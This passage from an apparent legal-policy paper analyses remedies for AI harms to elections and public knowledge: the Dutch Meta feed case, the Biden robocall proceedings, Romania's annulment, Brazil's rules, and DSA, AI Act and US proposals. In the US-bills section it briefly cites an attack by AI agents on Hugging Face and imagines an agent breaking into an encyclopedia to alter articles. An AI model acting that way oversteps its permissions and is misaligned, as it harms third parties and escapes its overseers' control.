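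In September 2025, the digital rights group Bits of Freedom used the lighter rules to sue Meta over the feeds on Facebook and Instagram. Its entry in the public register of collective claims, *Uittreksel voor het Centraal Register voor Collectieve Acties* (2025), describes the group it represented as all Dutch users and, in effect, all residents of the Netherlands, including those entitled to vote. Bits of Freedom alleged that feeds based on personal profiles harm society as a whole by distorting public debate and reinforcing polarisation.

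The claim relied on the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires very large platforms to offer at least one way of ordering posts that does not depend on profiling, and to make it easy for users to find and select. Meta offered a chronological feed, but it was hard to find, and the apps returned to the profiled feed whenever a user reopened them. On October 2, 2025, 24 days after Bits of Freedom served its claim, the Amsterdam District Court found that Meta had broken the law. Fabbri (2026) explains in *Ineffective by design* that the judge regarded free choice of a feed as fundamental to gathering information, which is essential to an election. Making users repeat the choice caused "choice fatigue" and infringed their autonomy.

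The court gave Meta two weeks to make each user's choice of feed permanent and the option easy to reach. Meta would owe Bits of Freedom €100,000 for each day it failed to comply fully, up to €5 million. Meta pointed to its own measures against election risks, but the court held that these did not replace its duties under the DSA, according to CADE's *Amsterdam court orders Meta to make no-profiling feeds easy to choose*.

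The deadline would have expired 13 days before the parliamentary election of October 29. Meta said it needed far longer, and on October 28 the appeals court suspended the order until the end of the year, so voters still had the old feeds on election day. The changes arrived on January 6, 2026, though about 4 percent of users were to wait until mid-March.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the order on March 10 in *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026). Meta argued mainly that the matter was no longer urgent. It had dropped its challenge to the finding that it had broken the DSA, which it intends to contest in separate proceedings. The judges held that a continuing violation is urgent by nature, whether or not an election is near. Bits of Freedom had asked them to raise the maximum penalty to €100 million. They doubled it to €10 million, because the original cap was too weak an incentive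 for a company of Meta's size.

Meta has since appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court. In August 2026, Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) reported that the company now appeared to comply, but that the two sides were still discussing whether it had done so on time. If a court decided that Meta had not fully complied because it left out 4 percent of users, the penalty would have run for about ten weeks, longer than the 50 days it took to reach the original cap.

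### What the Dutch route can achieve

Because the DSA contained a precise rule and Bits of Freedom asked only for compliance, the group did not have to prove that a profiled feed had changed anyone's vote. The group and other organisations had complained to the Irish regulator in April 2025 (Golunova, 2025, *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right*), but the Dutch court acted first. Meta objected that European regulators, not national courts, should decide such questions. The Dutch government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the judge had only interpreted existing European rules.

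The order's effect on public debate is less certain. Before the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta moved a large group of consenting users to chronological feeds for three months. The change did not significantly affect their polarisation or political knowledge, and they saw more posts from untrustworthy sources. The order gives Dutch users more control over what they read, which has value in itself, but it is weak evidence that a court can restore public knowledge by changing a feed.

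A Dutch foundation suing over the wrong-answers case would probably have standing, but it would have to show that the company had breached a legal duty. Environmental groups have sued Shell under the unwritten duty of care in Dutch tort law. In 2024 the appeals court in The Hague accepted that Shell has a duty to limit its emissions, but refused to order a particular percentage cut because there was not enough scientific consensus on a figure for a single company. A court might similarly agree that a chatbot's developer must take care over voting information, but decline to set an acceptable error rate. The court could more easily order the company to correct one known false deadline.

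### Consumers and missing groups in EU law

The EU's Representative Actions Directive (2020/1828) requires every member state to let approved organisations sue companies that break any of a long list of EU laws. The AI Act added its own rules to that list. An organisation seeking an order to stop a violation needs no mandate from consumers and no proof of loss or fault. It can also seek redress such as compensation or refunds, but then the court must be able to determine which consumers should benefit.

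The directive protects only the collective interests of consumers, meaning people acting outside their trade or profession. If a company falsely advertised its assistant as reliable on voting, a consumer association could seek an order against the advertisement under the rules on unfair commercial practices that the directive lists. As under American deception law, the claim would not cover citizens who never use the assistant.

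According to an article on the blog Transformative Private Law, which summarises a longer 2026 paper, the AI Act repeatedly refers to risks to "groups of persons" but gives those groups no collective claim of their own. The Representative Actions Directive does not cover workers scored by software, students ranked by it or welfare recipients flagged by it for fraud, because they are not acting as consumers. Data protection law helps only identifiable people, and identifying them is difficult when a system creates the group itself, for instance by labelling some users "persuadable".

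The article recommends letting representative claims cover everyone affected unless they opt out, and accepting online expressions of support as proof that an organisation is representative. Dutch judges have already counted "likes" on a web page as such proof in a privacy claim against Oracle and Salesforce. The article also suggests dividing claimants into categories so that courts don't have to assess each person's loss. These changes would help the "persuadable" voters whom a campaign manipulated, but not the rest of the electorate.

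### Product liability and the withdrawn AI directive

From December 9, 2026, the EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. As in American products liability, the claimant does not have to prove carelessness, and a court can order the company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the damage.

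These rules make claims easier without widening the kinds of harm they cover. Only a natural person can claim, and only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, or the loss of data not used for professional purposes. The rules do not cover a missed registration deadline or a distorted election result, and the public as a whole cannot claim because it is not a natural person.

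The directive also distinguishes software from information, which its preamble says is not a product. The EU's Court of Justice made a similar distinction in 2021, in a case about an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a toxic reaction, but the court held that inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A claimant could argue that a chatbot differs because its software generates the advice. A court may accept this when someone is physically hurt, but the argument would not help a voter who was only misinformed.

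The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have applied to negligence claims under national law. It would have allowed courts to order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and to presume that a company's fault had caused what its system produced or failed to produce.

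Suppose a company neglects a legal duty to test its assistant, the assistant gives a voter the wrong deadline, and she misses the election. The presumption could have linked the neglected testing to the wrong answer. She would still have had to prove that the answer made her miss the deadline, and to find a national law that compensates for a lost vote. A general assistant might not have qualified as high-risk, because the AI Act puts election systems in that category if they are intended to influence the result or how people vote. For systems that are not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the court found the causal link excessively difficult to prove.

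The proposal would have been least useful in the earlier example of 3,000 diverted votes, because a company's records could not show which users had changed their votes. The Commission planned to let organisations bring these claims through the Representative Actions Directive, but only for damage to particular people.

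## Election law remedies

Elections, unlike most other shared goods, have their own body of law. In most democracies it lets candidates, and often voters, challenge a result without proving that they lost money, and it gives a court or commission power to punish offenders or order a new vote. Legislators wrote much of it to stop bribery and ballot-box stuffing. The New Hampshire robocalls of January 2024 are a good test of how well it handles AI, because a federal regulator, a state prosecutor and a voters' organisation all pursued the same man over them.

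### The New Hampshire robocall

Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote a script telling Democrats to "save" their vote for November and skip the presidential primary. An acquaintance used an online tool to make a recording of it in President Biden's voice for $150. On January 21, two days before the primary, a calling company sent the recording to New Hampshire voters in 9,581 calls. Caller ID showed the number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party, who was running a campaign to write Biden's name on the ballot and had nothing to do with the calls.

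| Proceeding | Legal basis | Injury required | Outcome | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal fine on Kramer | Truth in Caller ID Act | None, if he intended to defraud or cause harm | $6 million fine, September 2024 | Apparently none collected |
| Federal settlement with the carrier, Lingo Telecom | Rules on verifying callers' numbers | None | Settlement, August 2024 | Lingo agreed to pay $1 million |
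| State prosecution of Kramer | Voter suppression and impersonating a candidate | None, since an attempt is enough | Acquittal, June 2025 | None |
| Civil suit by the League of Women Voters and three voters | Voting Rights Act, a federal robocall law and two state election laws | Receiving a call, or having to counteract the calls | Default judgment and nationwide injunction | $7,500 awarded to each voter, with no sign of payment |

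The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services, imposed the fine for the false caller ID, not the false message. The Truth in Caller ID Act forbids sending misleading caller information with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. Unlike fraud law, the statute does not require anybody to have relied on the lie, as the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) explains, so the FCC didn't have to find a voter who had stayed home because of the call.

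The FCC calculated the fine by starting from $1,000 a call, doubling that because the misconduct was deliberate and egregious, and applying it to the 3,000 calls its staff had verified. The legal maximum was $14,067 a call, or about $135 million for all 9,581 calls.

In *FCC v. AT&T* (June 2026), the Supreme Court held 8–1 that the FCC may assess such fines without a jury because its orders do not themselves compel anyone to pay. If the target refuses, the Justice Department has to sue and prove the case from scratch. Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Decision Elevates DOJ’s Role in Future FCC Enforcement Actions* (2026), co-written by the FCC's former enforcement chief, concludes that a fine is effectively unenforceable if the department declines to sue. The department has won a judgment of nearly $10 million in such a case, against a man named Rhodes who made thousands of harassing spoofed calls.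 It does not appear to have sued Kramer, who told the Associated Press that he would not pay.

Lingo, which had put some of the calls onto the telephone network, was easier to deal with because a carrier, unlike a lone consultant, needs the FCC's goodwill to stay in business. The FCC proposed a $2 million fine, and Lingo settled for $1 million and agreed to check its customers more carefully.

The criminal case began with an indictment in May 2024 (New Hampshire Department of Justice, *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls*, 2024). State law makes it a felony to knowingly use deceptive information to try to deter someone from voting, so here too prosecutors did not have to find a voter whom the calls had deceived. Kramer admitted that he had organised the calls and said he wanted to show that AI needed regulation. He argued that the primary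 was a meaningless straw poll, because the national party had not sanctioned it, and that Biden was not a declared candidate in it. The jury acquitted him on all charges (Ramer, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, 2025). Juries don't give reasons, but the defence shows how a statute written to protect "elections" and "candidates" can fail to cover an unusual vote.

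The League's civil suit succeeded although the three individual plaintiffs had all recognised the call as a fake and voted anyway. The US District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) treats them as victims of an unlawful attempt, because the Voting Rights Act forbids attempts to intimidate, threaten or coerce voters. Courts disagree about whether private people can sue under that provision, and the magistrate judge assumed, without deciding, that they can. The damages came from robocall laws that set fixed sums, with each voter entitled to $500 under the federal law and $2,000 under the state ones. The judge recommended tripling the total because Kramer had acted knowingly. If the recipients of all 9,581 calls had won the same amount, Kramer would have owed about $72 million.

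Like the housing nonprofit in *Havens*, the League itself had standing because the calls had interfered with its work of advising voters. It asked for an order requiring Kramer to obey the relevant laws. The magistrate judge thought that too vague and instead recommended barring him from five kinds of conduct anywhere in the United States, including robocalls that attribute invented words to someone. The district judge accepted the recommendations, according to The Center Square. Kramer's acquittal did not block the civil claims, because they require less proof. The FCC's fine helped the voters even though he hadn't paid it, because the agency's findings served as evidence that he had acted knowingly.

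These statutes largely solve the problem of the missing victim by punishing the attempt. But none of the proceedings produced an estimate of how many people stayed home, and the earliest penalty came seven months after the primary. Voters' only protection before the polls opened was publicity. The woman whose phone number Kramer had spoofed spent that evening and the next day correcting the message, and the attorney general announced an investigation the day before the vote.

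### When a court can cancel an election

Annulment cancels an election result and usually leads to a new vote. It is the only remedy meant to restore the democratic good, since fines and injunctions leave the result in place, but it also discards the choices of honest voters.

The usual European standard is that a court should be able to annul an election if irregularities may have affected the outcome. It comes from the Venice Commission, a body of constitutional experts that advises the Council of Europe. Countries apply the standard differently. According to the commission's *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025), Norway and Romania appear to require that an effect be more likely than not, while Estonia and Serbia accept a possible effect. The commission asks for "genuine and objective doubts" about the result and thinks that requiring proof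 of a changed result would be too strict.

Some irregularities are easy to assess, such as when officials lose 5,000 ballots in a race won by 4,000 votes, which plainly puts the result in doubt. Breaches of campaign rules are much harder to assess because nobody can count the votes they moved. Still, candidate B in the earlier example would have better prospects under election law than in a damages suit. If the assistant's conduct had broken an election rule, she could still win even if the margin of error on the number of votes it moved extended below the 2,000 she needed.

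Some laws allow an election to be overturned without calculating whether misconduct changed the result. In 2010 a British election court cancelled Phil Woolas's 103-vote victory in a parliamentary seat because his campaign literature had made false statements about his opponent's personal conduct that he did not believe to be true. North Carolina's elections board can order a new vote if irregularities taint the whole election and cast doubt on its fairness. It did this in 2019 for a seat in Congress, after an operative working for the Republican candidate had illegally collected postal ballots. In both cases the culprit was known and was either the candidate or someone working for him, which made the remedy easier to accept.

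### Romania's cancelled presidential election

Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom polls had given little chance, led the first round of Romania's presidential election on November 24, 2024, with 22.94 percent of the vote. The Constitutional Court confirmed the result on December 2. Two days later the president declassified notes from the intelligence services and the interior ministry. On December 6, two days before the runoff and after Romanians abroad had started voting, the court unanimously cancelled the whole election.

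The notes described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active shortly before the vote, and a user who had paid $381,000 to people promoting Georgescu. Georgescu's videos lacked the labels required on election advertising, and he had reported spending nothing on his campaign.

The Constitutional Court of Romania held in *Hotărârea nr.32 din 6 decembrie 2024* (2024) that a voter's freedom to form an opinion includes a right to correct information about the candidates and protection against undue influence through unlawful acts. This comes closer to treating an epistemic good as something a court can protect than any of the American decisions on nuisance or standing. The court also found that the campaign had denied the other candidates an equal chance, since more exposure for one meant less for the rest, and that its declared budget of zero was plainly inconsistent with its scale.

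The ruling does not estimate how many votes the campaign moved. The court could have addressed the effect on the outcome, because only about 2,700 votes separated second place from third, and even a small shift could have changed who reached the runoff. The ruling also refers repeatedly to artificial intelligence without identifying a single AI-generated item.

The analyst Gabriel Elefteriu told Brussels Signal (2025) that the documents contained no concrete evidence of Russian interference and no credible link between Georgescu and Russia. Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn't* (2024) called the decision "extreme and deeply concerning" and noted that the same court had declined to annul the vote four days earlier. The Venice Commission refused to judge the Romanian case but advised that such rulings should identify the violations and evidence precisely and must not rest solely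 on classified intelligence. Romania did publish its notes, but they mostly gave the agencies' conclusions, not the material behind them.

The commission also accepted that foreign interference and gross breaches of campaign rules can justify annulment. The objection to the Romanian ruling is therefore mainly to its reasoning. The ruling's strongest ground was campaign finance, because a court can compare a candidate's declared budget with the visible campaign without guessing what voters were thinking.

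Georgescu had little chance to answer the allegations before the ruling and could not appeal it. In *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights rejected his complaint without examining the evidence, because the Convention's right to free elections covers only elections to the legislature, and Romania's president is not part of it.

Later inquiries have implicated different actors. In December 2024, the Romanian news site Snoop reported that tax investigators had traced one of the suspicious TikTok campaigns to the National Liberal Party, which had its own candidate in the race. The party said somebody had hijacked its campaign to help Georgescu. In September 2025, prosecutors charged Georgescu with supporting a plan for violent unrest after the annulment and described a Russian-linked disinformation effort. He denies wrongdoing. The charges mostly concern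 events after the vote, so even a conviction would not show that the first round was distorted.

The rerun in May 2025 had different leading candidates. Officials barred Georgescu in March, and another far-right candidate, George Simion, won the first round with about 41 percent. Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest, beat him in the runoff with nearly 54 percent. Elena Lasconi had earned a place in the cancelled runoff, and nobody had accused her of anything, but she received less than 3 percent in the rerun. The cancellation let voters choose again, but it could not restore her place in the original runoff.

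It also gave losing sides a new argument. The following year, the Constitutional Court of Romania (2025) considered an applicant's claim that campaign slogans had manipulated voters' will, but Dan's victory stood. All campaign slogans are meant to influence voters, so a court that accepts manipulation as a ground for annulment must always require that somebody broke a specific rule.

### Brazil's electoral court

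Brazil's Superior Electoral Court, the highest of the country's separate electoral courts, writes campaign regulations as well as judging cases. In February 2024 it banned deepfakes from campaigns. The rule covers synthetic audio or video that alters a person's image or voice to harm or favour a candidate, even if that person consents. Campaigns must label other AI-generated material. A candidate who breaks the ban can lose the right to run or, if elected, lose office.

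Brazil's Superior Electoral Court has already removed a legislator from office for spreading false information. On election day in 2018, Fernando Francischini, a candidate for the state legislature in Paraná, claimed in a live broadcast that voting machines had been rigged against Jair Bolsonaro. He won his seat, but the court removed him in 2021 because his claim had damaged confidence in the vote. The court didn't have to identify a rival who had been defamed or a voter who had been misled.

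Speed is the other main difference from New Hampshire. Under a 2022 resolution, the court can order a platform to take down seriously false claims about the electoral process within two hours, or one hour around polling day. The fine for missing the deadline is R$100,000 to R$150,000 an hour. For the general election of October 2026, the court added a ban on new AI-made content showing candidates or public figures from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it. It also banned AI services from recommending candidates, even when a user asks.

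The study mentioned earlier found that the main AI platforms were breaking the rules. It is too early to judge the heavier penalties, because opponents can still sue the winners until officials certify them in December, and those suits can take years (the one against Francischini took three).

The Brazilian ban covers flattering deepfakes too, so it avoids the viewpoint discrimination that the federal judge found in *Kohls*. It would probably still fail in the United States because it covers harmless fakes. Brazilian critics object that one court writes the rules, orders the removals and then hears the challenges. That concentration of power makes a one-hour deadline possible, but the speed is also dangerous, because a mistaken order on the eve of a vote can suppress a true claim until it no longer matters.

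### Sudden acts and slow decline

Election law works best against sudden, traceable acts such as the fake-call case. The wrong-answers case is harder because most election offences require intent. An order on the Brazilian model could still help. If an election office told the company that its assistant was giving out an old registration deadline, a court could then order a correction within hours, and any failure to comply would be deliberate.

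These remedies do not address a gradual loss of trust in elections. Suppose the share of citizens who believe that their elections are honest falls from 70 to 55 percent over six years, partly because of AI-generated rumours that circulate mostly between campaigns, when campaign rules often don't apply. No single result is suspect, so a court has nothing to annul, and the time limits for challenging each election have expired. The Venice Commission would let a court consider the combined effect of many small irregularities that would not individually justify annulment, but only those that affected the election being challenged.

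## Regulation before and instead of lawsuits

Courts usually deal with harm after it has happened, and a slow loss of trust in elections may never lead to a case. A regulator can act earlier, without anyone having to find a voter whom an AI assistant misled. It can require a company to test its assistant before a campaign, publish the error rate and correct the mistakes. The European Union has gone furthest in this direction, with a law that requires the largest online services to manage their effects on civic debate and elections. American laws on advanced AI mostly concern mass casualties, cyberattacks and large property losses.

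### Shavell's comparison of lawsuits and rules

The usual starting point is the work of Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations that decide whether lawsuits or rules control a risk better:

- **Knowledge.** If companies understand their risks better than officials do, liability has the advantage, because it leaves the choice of precautions to them.
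- **Ability to pay.** Someone who could never pay for the harm has less reason to prevent it, which favours rules.
- **Escaping suit.** Rules also do better when victims are unlikely to sue.
- **Administrative cost.** Lawsuits cost money mainly when harm occurs, while a regulator has to check careful companies too.

He concluded that ordinary accidents belong mainly to liability, and that serious hazards to health and the environment need direct rules.

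Shavell had already worked out much of the argument mathematically in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). A company spends an amount x on precautions. The chance of harm, p(x), falls as spending rises, and the harm costs h. The best result for society is the lowest value of:

x + p(x) × h

A company that fears only lawsuits minimises something smaller, because it multiplies the harm by q, the chance that somebody sues:

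x + p(x) × q × h

If a company's assets are worth less than the harm it could cause, the threat of a lawsuit makes it consider only the loss of those assets, not the full harm. A regulator avoids this problem but can't tell the more dangerous companies from the others, so it sets one standard to suit the average.

Suppose two AI companies could each spread false voting information, one doing $4 million of harm and the other $196 million. Without testing, the harm is certain. Spending x million dollars on testing reduces its probability to 1/(1 + x), so $1 million halves it and $9 million cuts it to one in ten. The combined cost of testing and the remaining expected harm is lowest, at $30 million, when the less dangerous company spends $1 million and the other spends $13 million. If both must meet the same standard, the best one is $9 million each, which is too much for the less dangerous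 company and too little for the other.

| Chance that anyone sues | Lawsuits alone | $9 million standard alone | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | $30 million | $38 million | $30 million (no standard needed) |
| 1 in 4 | $38 million | $38 million | $37 million ($1 million standard plus lawsuits) |
| 1 in 49 | $103 million | $38 million | $38 million ($9 million standard, to which lawsuits add nothing) |

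For diffuse informational harm, the chance of a suit is probably at or below the bottom of this range. A court could in theory make up for a 1-in-49 chance by multiplying damages by 49, but no multiplier works if nobody has a claim. The model also treats harm as a known sum of money, and for public knowledge that sum is the hardest thing to establish.

Liability is a poor remedy in the fake-call case because the culprit may be unable to pay damages. Rules for telephone carriers are more promising, as the settlement with Lingo showed.

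When an AI assistant gives voters wrong answers, the company behind it can pay damages and knows the assistant far better than any official does. Both facts would normally favour liability, but misled voters will almost never sue. The regulator's lack of knowledge also matters less than usual, because anyone can ask an assistant 900 questions and compare the answers with official sources, as the Institute for Strategic Dialogue did.

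It isn't practical to sue or inspect the thousands of contributors in the flooded-source case. A rule could instead apply to the few companies whose models write the text. These companies don't know where users paste it, but they could mark it so that editors can find it.

### Systemic risk under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which the Dutch court enforced against Meta, applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines that reach at least a tenth of the EU's population each month, or about 45 million people. The European Commission added ChatGPT to this group as a search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). These rules take effect four months after a company receives notice, so ChatGPT's first risk assessment is due in December.

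Article 34 requires these companies to assess the systemic risks that their services create, at least once a year and before they launch any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. It lists four kinds:

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, including freedom of expression
- harm to civic discourse, elections or public security
- harm relating to gender-based violence, public health, children, or people's physical and mental well-being

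Including civic discourse and elections gives legal protection to a democratic good regardless of who owns it. The harm can be foreseeable rather than actual, and the content that causes it can be lawful.

Article 35 then requires companies to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks. A company might change the design of its service or its recommendation system, or label deepfakes. An independent auditor checks its compliance every year, and approved researchers can obtain data to study the risks. The Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. For Meta, whose 2024 revenue was about $164.5 billion, the cap would be nearly $10 billion.

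Because France is due to elect a president in spring 2027, OpenAI should consider how often ChatGPT gives French voters wrong voting dates or rules, and correct any serious fault. If it ignored the problem, the European Commission could act without finding a voter who had missed the election. It is less clear whether a designation as a search engine covers answers ChatGPT composes without searching the web.

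The law fits the flooded-source case less well. Wikipedia has been on the Commission's list since 2023, so the Wikimedia Foundation must assess and reduce the risk from unreliable generated text. The developer whose model generated the text has no such duty unless its own service is on the list.

The European Commission's non-binding 2024 election guidelines advise platforms to direct users to official voting information and label deepfakes. The Commission is updating them because of generative AI and more sophisticated manipulation (*Commission invites views on draft revised election guidelines under Digital Services Act*).

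### What the Commission has enforced

The Commission issued its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X, on December 5, 2025. Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, describes three breaches. X's paid blue checkmark deceived users about who was behind an account, its register of advertisements was unreliable, and it obstructed researchers who wanted public data. *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* adds that this obstruction undermined research into several systemic risks. The decision therefore helps people who study harm to civic discourse, but it does not find that X caused such harm.

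Enforcement in 2026 has mostly concerned other harms. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (2026), by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, highlights children's safety and addictive design. MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) reports a July finding against Meta over infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations. EUbusiness' *EU charges TikTok with breaching online safety rules for children* (2026) reports that, in the same month, the Commission also preliminarily found that TikTok's accounts for minors were not safe enough.

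The most useful precedent for false information is the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (December 3, 2026). It concerns scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, some of which used AI to impersonate public figures. Millions of them had appeared billions of times in the EU. The Commission criticised both Meta's analysis of the risk and its response. Meta had identified the problem, but the problem remained largely unchanged over four annual assessments. The Commission also faulted Meta for failing to detect fake accounts that posted scams in bulk, and proposed checks on advertisers' identities. Meta can still reply before any final decision.

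The same reasoning could apply to an assistant that gave wrong voting information in successive annual assessments. But scams are illegal and take money from particular people, so in scam cases the Commission does not have to decide how much misinformation a democracy can tolerate.

No DSA penalty appears to rest on harm to civic discourse itself. In December 2024, after Romania cancelled its presidential election, the Commission opened an investigation into whether TikTok had managed election risks properly. It does not appear to have reached a decision. The duty to manage these risks is legally binding, but nobody knows how much evidence the Commission would need to prove a breach or how closely judges would check its reasoning.

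### Systemic risks and labels under the AI Act

The DSA regulates services, while the EU's AI Act also regulates the models behind them. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that significantly affects the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". The preamble mentions democratic processes and false content. The Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

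Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers should always consider, alongside loss of control, cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This framework is well suited to a model that could run a persuasive campaign aimed at millions of voters.

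A wrong registration deadline does not fit the Act's definition well. The definition requires a danger that comes from a model's advanced capabilities, and an assistant that repeats an old date does so because its capabilities are too limited. The assistant's wide use could still make the effects large, but the company would have a good argument that the risk is not specific to powerful models.

The Act's definition of a serious incident is narrower still. It covers deaths, serious injury to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious damage to property or the environment, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. It doesn't list damage to an election. A regulator could try to use the fundamental rights category, because the EU's Charter protects the right to vote in European and municipal elections. But it would have to identify an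 EU obligation that the incident breached, and those Charter rights don't cover a national presidential election like Romania's.

The Act's stricter duties for high-risk systems cover tools meant to influence voters, but probably not a general assistant. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027.

Labelling duties have applied since August 2, 2026. Companies must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious, and must put machine-readable marks in generated text, images, audio and video. The July amendment gave companies until December 2, 2026 to add the marks for systems already on the market. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it was made with AI. They must do the same for generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it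 and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

These rules leave a large gap in the flooded-source case because they exempt personal, non-professional use. A volunteer who pastes generated text into Wikipedia has no duty to disclose it. The developer's hidden mark could help editors find the passage, but paraphrasing can remove it. A label also doesn't show whether the text is accurate, so an assistant can comply with all these rules and still give voters the wrong polling place.

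### Three proposals in Congress

The United States has no federal law like the DSA or the AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals as they stood on December 4, 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who would evaluate models | Main requirement |
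|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | Approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft (Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Compliance with government safety standards |

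The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. It would let federal officials limit how fast models' capabilities grow and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most other measures would not begin for 18 months.

The liability provision would suit cases such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. If an agent broke into an encyclopedia and changed its articles, the site's owner could also have a claim as a third party. But a user who asks an AI assistant for a voting deadline is not obviously a third party, and a wrong answer is hardly an action against her. A citizen who never used the assistant would have an even weaker claim. The draft would therefore make it easier for victims to sue, but it would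 not create a claim for harm that has no particular victim.

The evaluations would help only if the regulator chose to include accuracy about elections. All three proposals mainly address catastrophic dangers, and testing whether a model can break into computers, for example, doesn't show how often it gives a wrong voter registration date.

Congress may not pass any of these bills. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that no AI bill approved by a House committee over the summer had reached the full House. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January must be reintroduced.

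### State laws and federal opposition

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An assistant that gave 100,000 voters the wrong deadline would fall far short of these thresholds, and so would a gradual decline in Wikipedia's accuracy.

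Another California law, the AI Transparency Act, requires large providers to put hidden marks in generated images, audio and video and to offer a free detection tool. The law would help an investigator trace a cloned voice, but it does not cover text, so it would not help Wikipedia's editors identify AI-written passages.

Federal officials have tried to limit state AI laws. A budget bill included a proposed moratorium on them, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it in July 2025. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Federal Trade Commission to explain when a state law that makes AI systems alter "truthful outputs" conflicts with the federal ban on deception. The order can't repeal a state law by itself. A narrow law on false registration deadlines should be fairly safe from a claim that it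 conflicts with the deception ban, because correcting a false date doesn't alter a truthful answer.

### Public assessments and public rights

Smuha proposed remedies for AI's societal harms based on EU environmental law. Under that law, anyone who wants to build a motorway must assess its effects on nature and let the public comment. An independent agency publishes data on the state of the environment. The public can also obtain official information and challenge certain decisions without having been injured.

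She first proposes requiring similar assessments for AI systems that could damage societal interests such as democracy and the rule of law. Developers would have to publish them and, where the stakes were high enough, consider the public's comments. An assessment of a voting assistant might list the languages tested, the error rate for each and the company's plan for correcting mistakes during a campaign. A charity that answers voters' calls could then point out a problem the company had missed.

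Smuha also wants a public body to monitor AI's effects on society over time. This could help future claims more than any change in the rules of evidence, because it would supply the baseline that courts now lack. Each year the body could survey what citizens know about voting rules, test the main AI assistants and check a sample of encyclopedia articles. Smuha concedes that interests such as the rule of law are harder to measure than oil spills, and suggests breaking them into smaller parts, as existing international indexes do.

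Her third proposal is a set of procedural rights that anyone could use. People could request information about public AI systems, take part in decisions about them and sue if an authority skipped the required assessment. These rights would cover an election office's chatbot. She suggests exploring whether they should extend to private services that have become part of public life, such as social media, and it would be reasonable to add popular AI assistants. In the United States, the rule against generalized grievances would keep most such suits out of federal court, though a state could allow them in its own courts.

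Smuha was assessing the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act, which gave citizens no right to complain to a regulator. The final Act lets anyone with grounds to suspect a violation complain to a national authority, even if the violation has not harmed them. It also requires public bodies to assess the effects of many high-risk systems on fundamental rights. But it does not give the public a right to comment on those assessments, and its ban on manipulative AI still requires significant harm to a person or group, so damage to society alone is not enough.

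### Levies, insurance and certification

A levy could charge companies for harm that nobody sues over. Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, argues that courts should apply liability in full and a tax should cover only the expected harm that lawsuits leave uncovered. In the earlier example, the more dangerous company would still cause $14 million of expected harm after spending the ideal amount on testing. If the chance of a suit were one in 49, it would expect to pay about $0.3 million in damages, so the levy would be about $13.7 million. A court can wait to see what harm occurs, but the state would have to estimate it in advance, which almost nobody could do credibly for harm to public knowledge.

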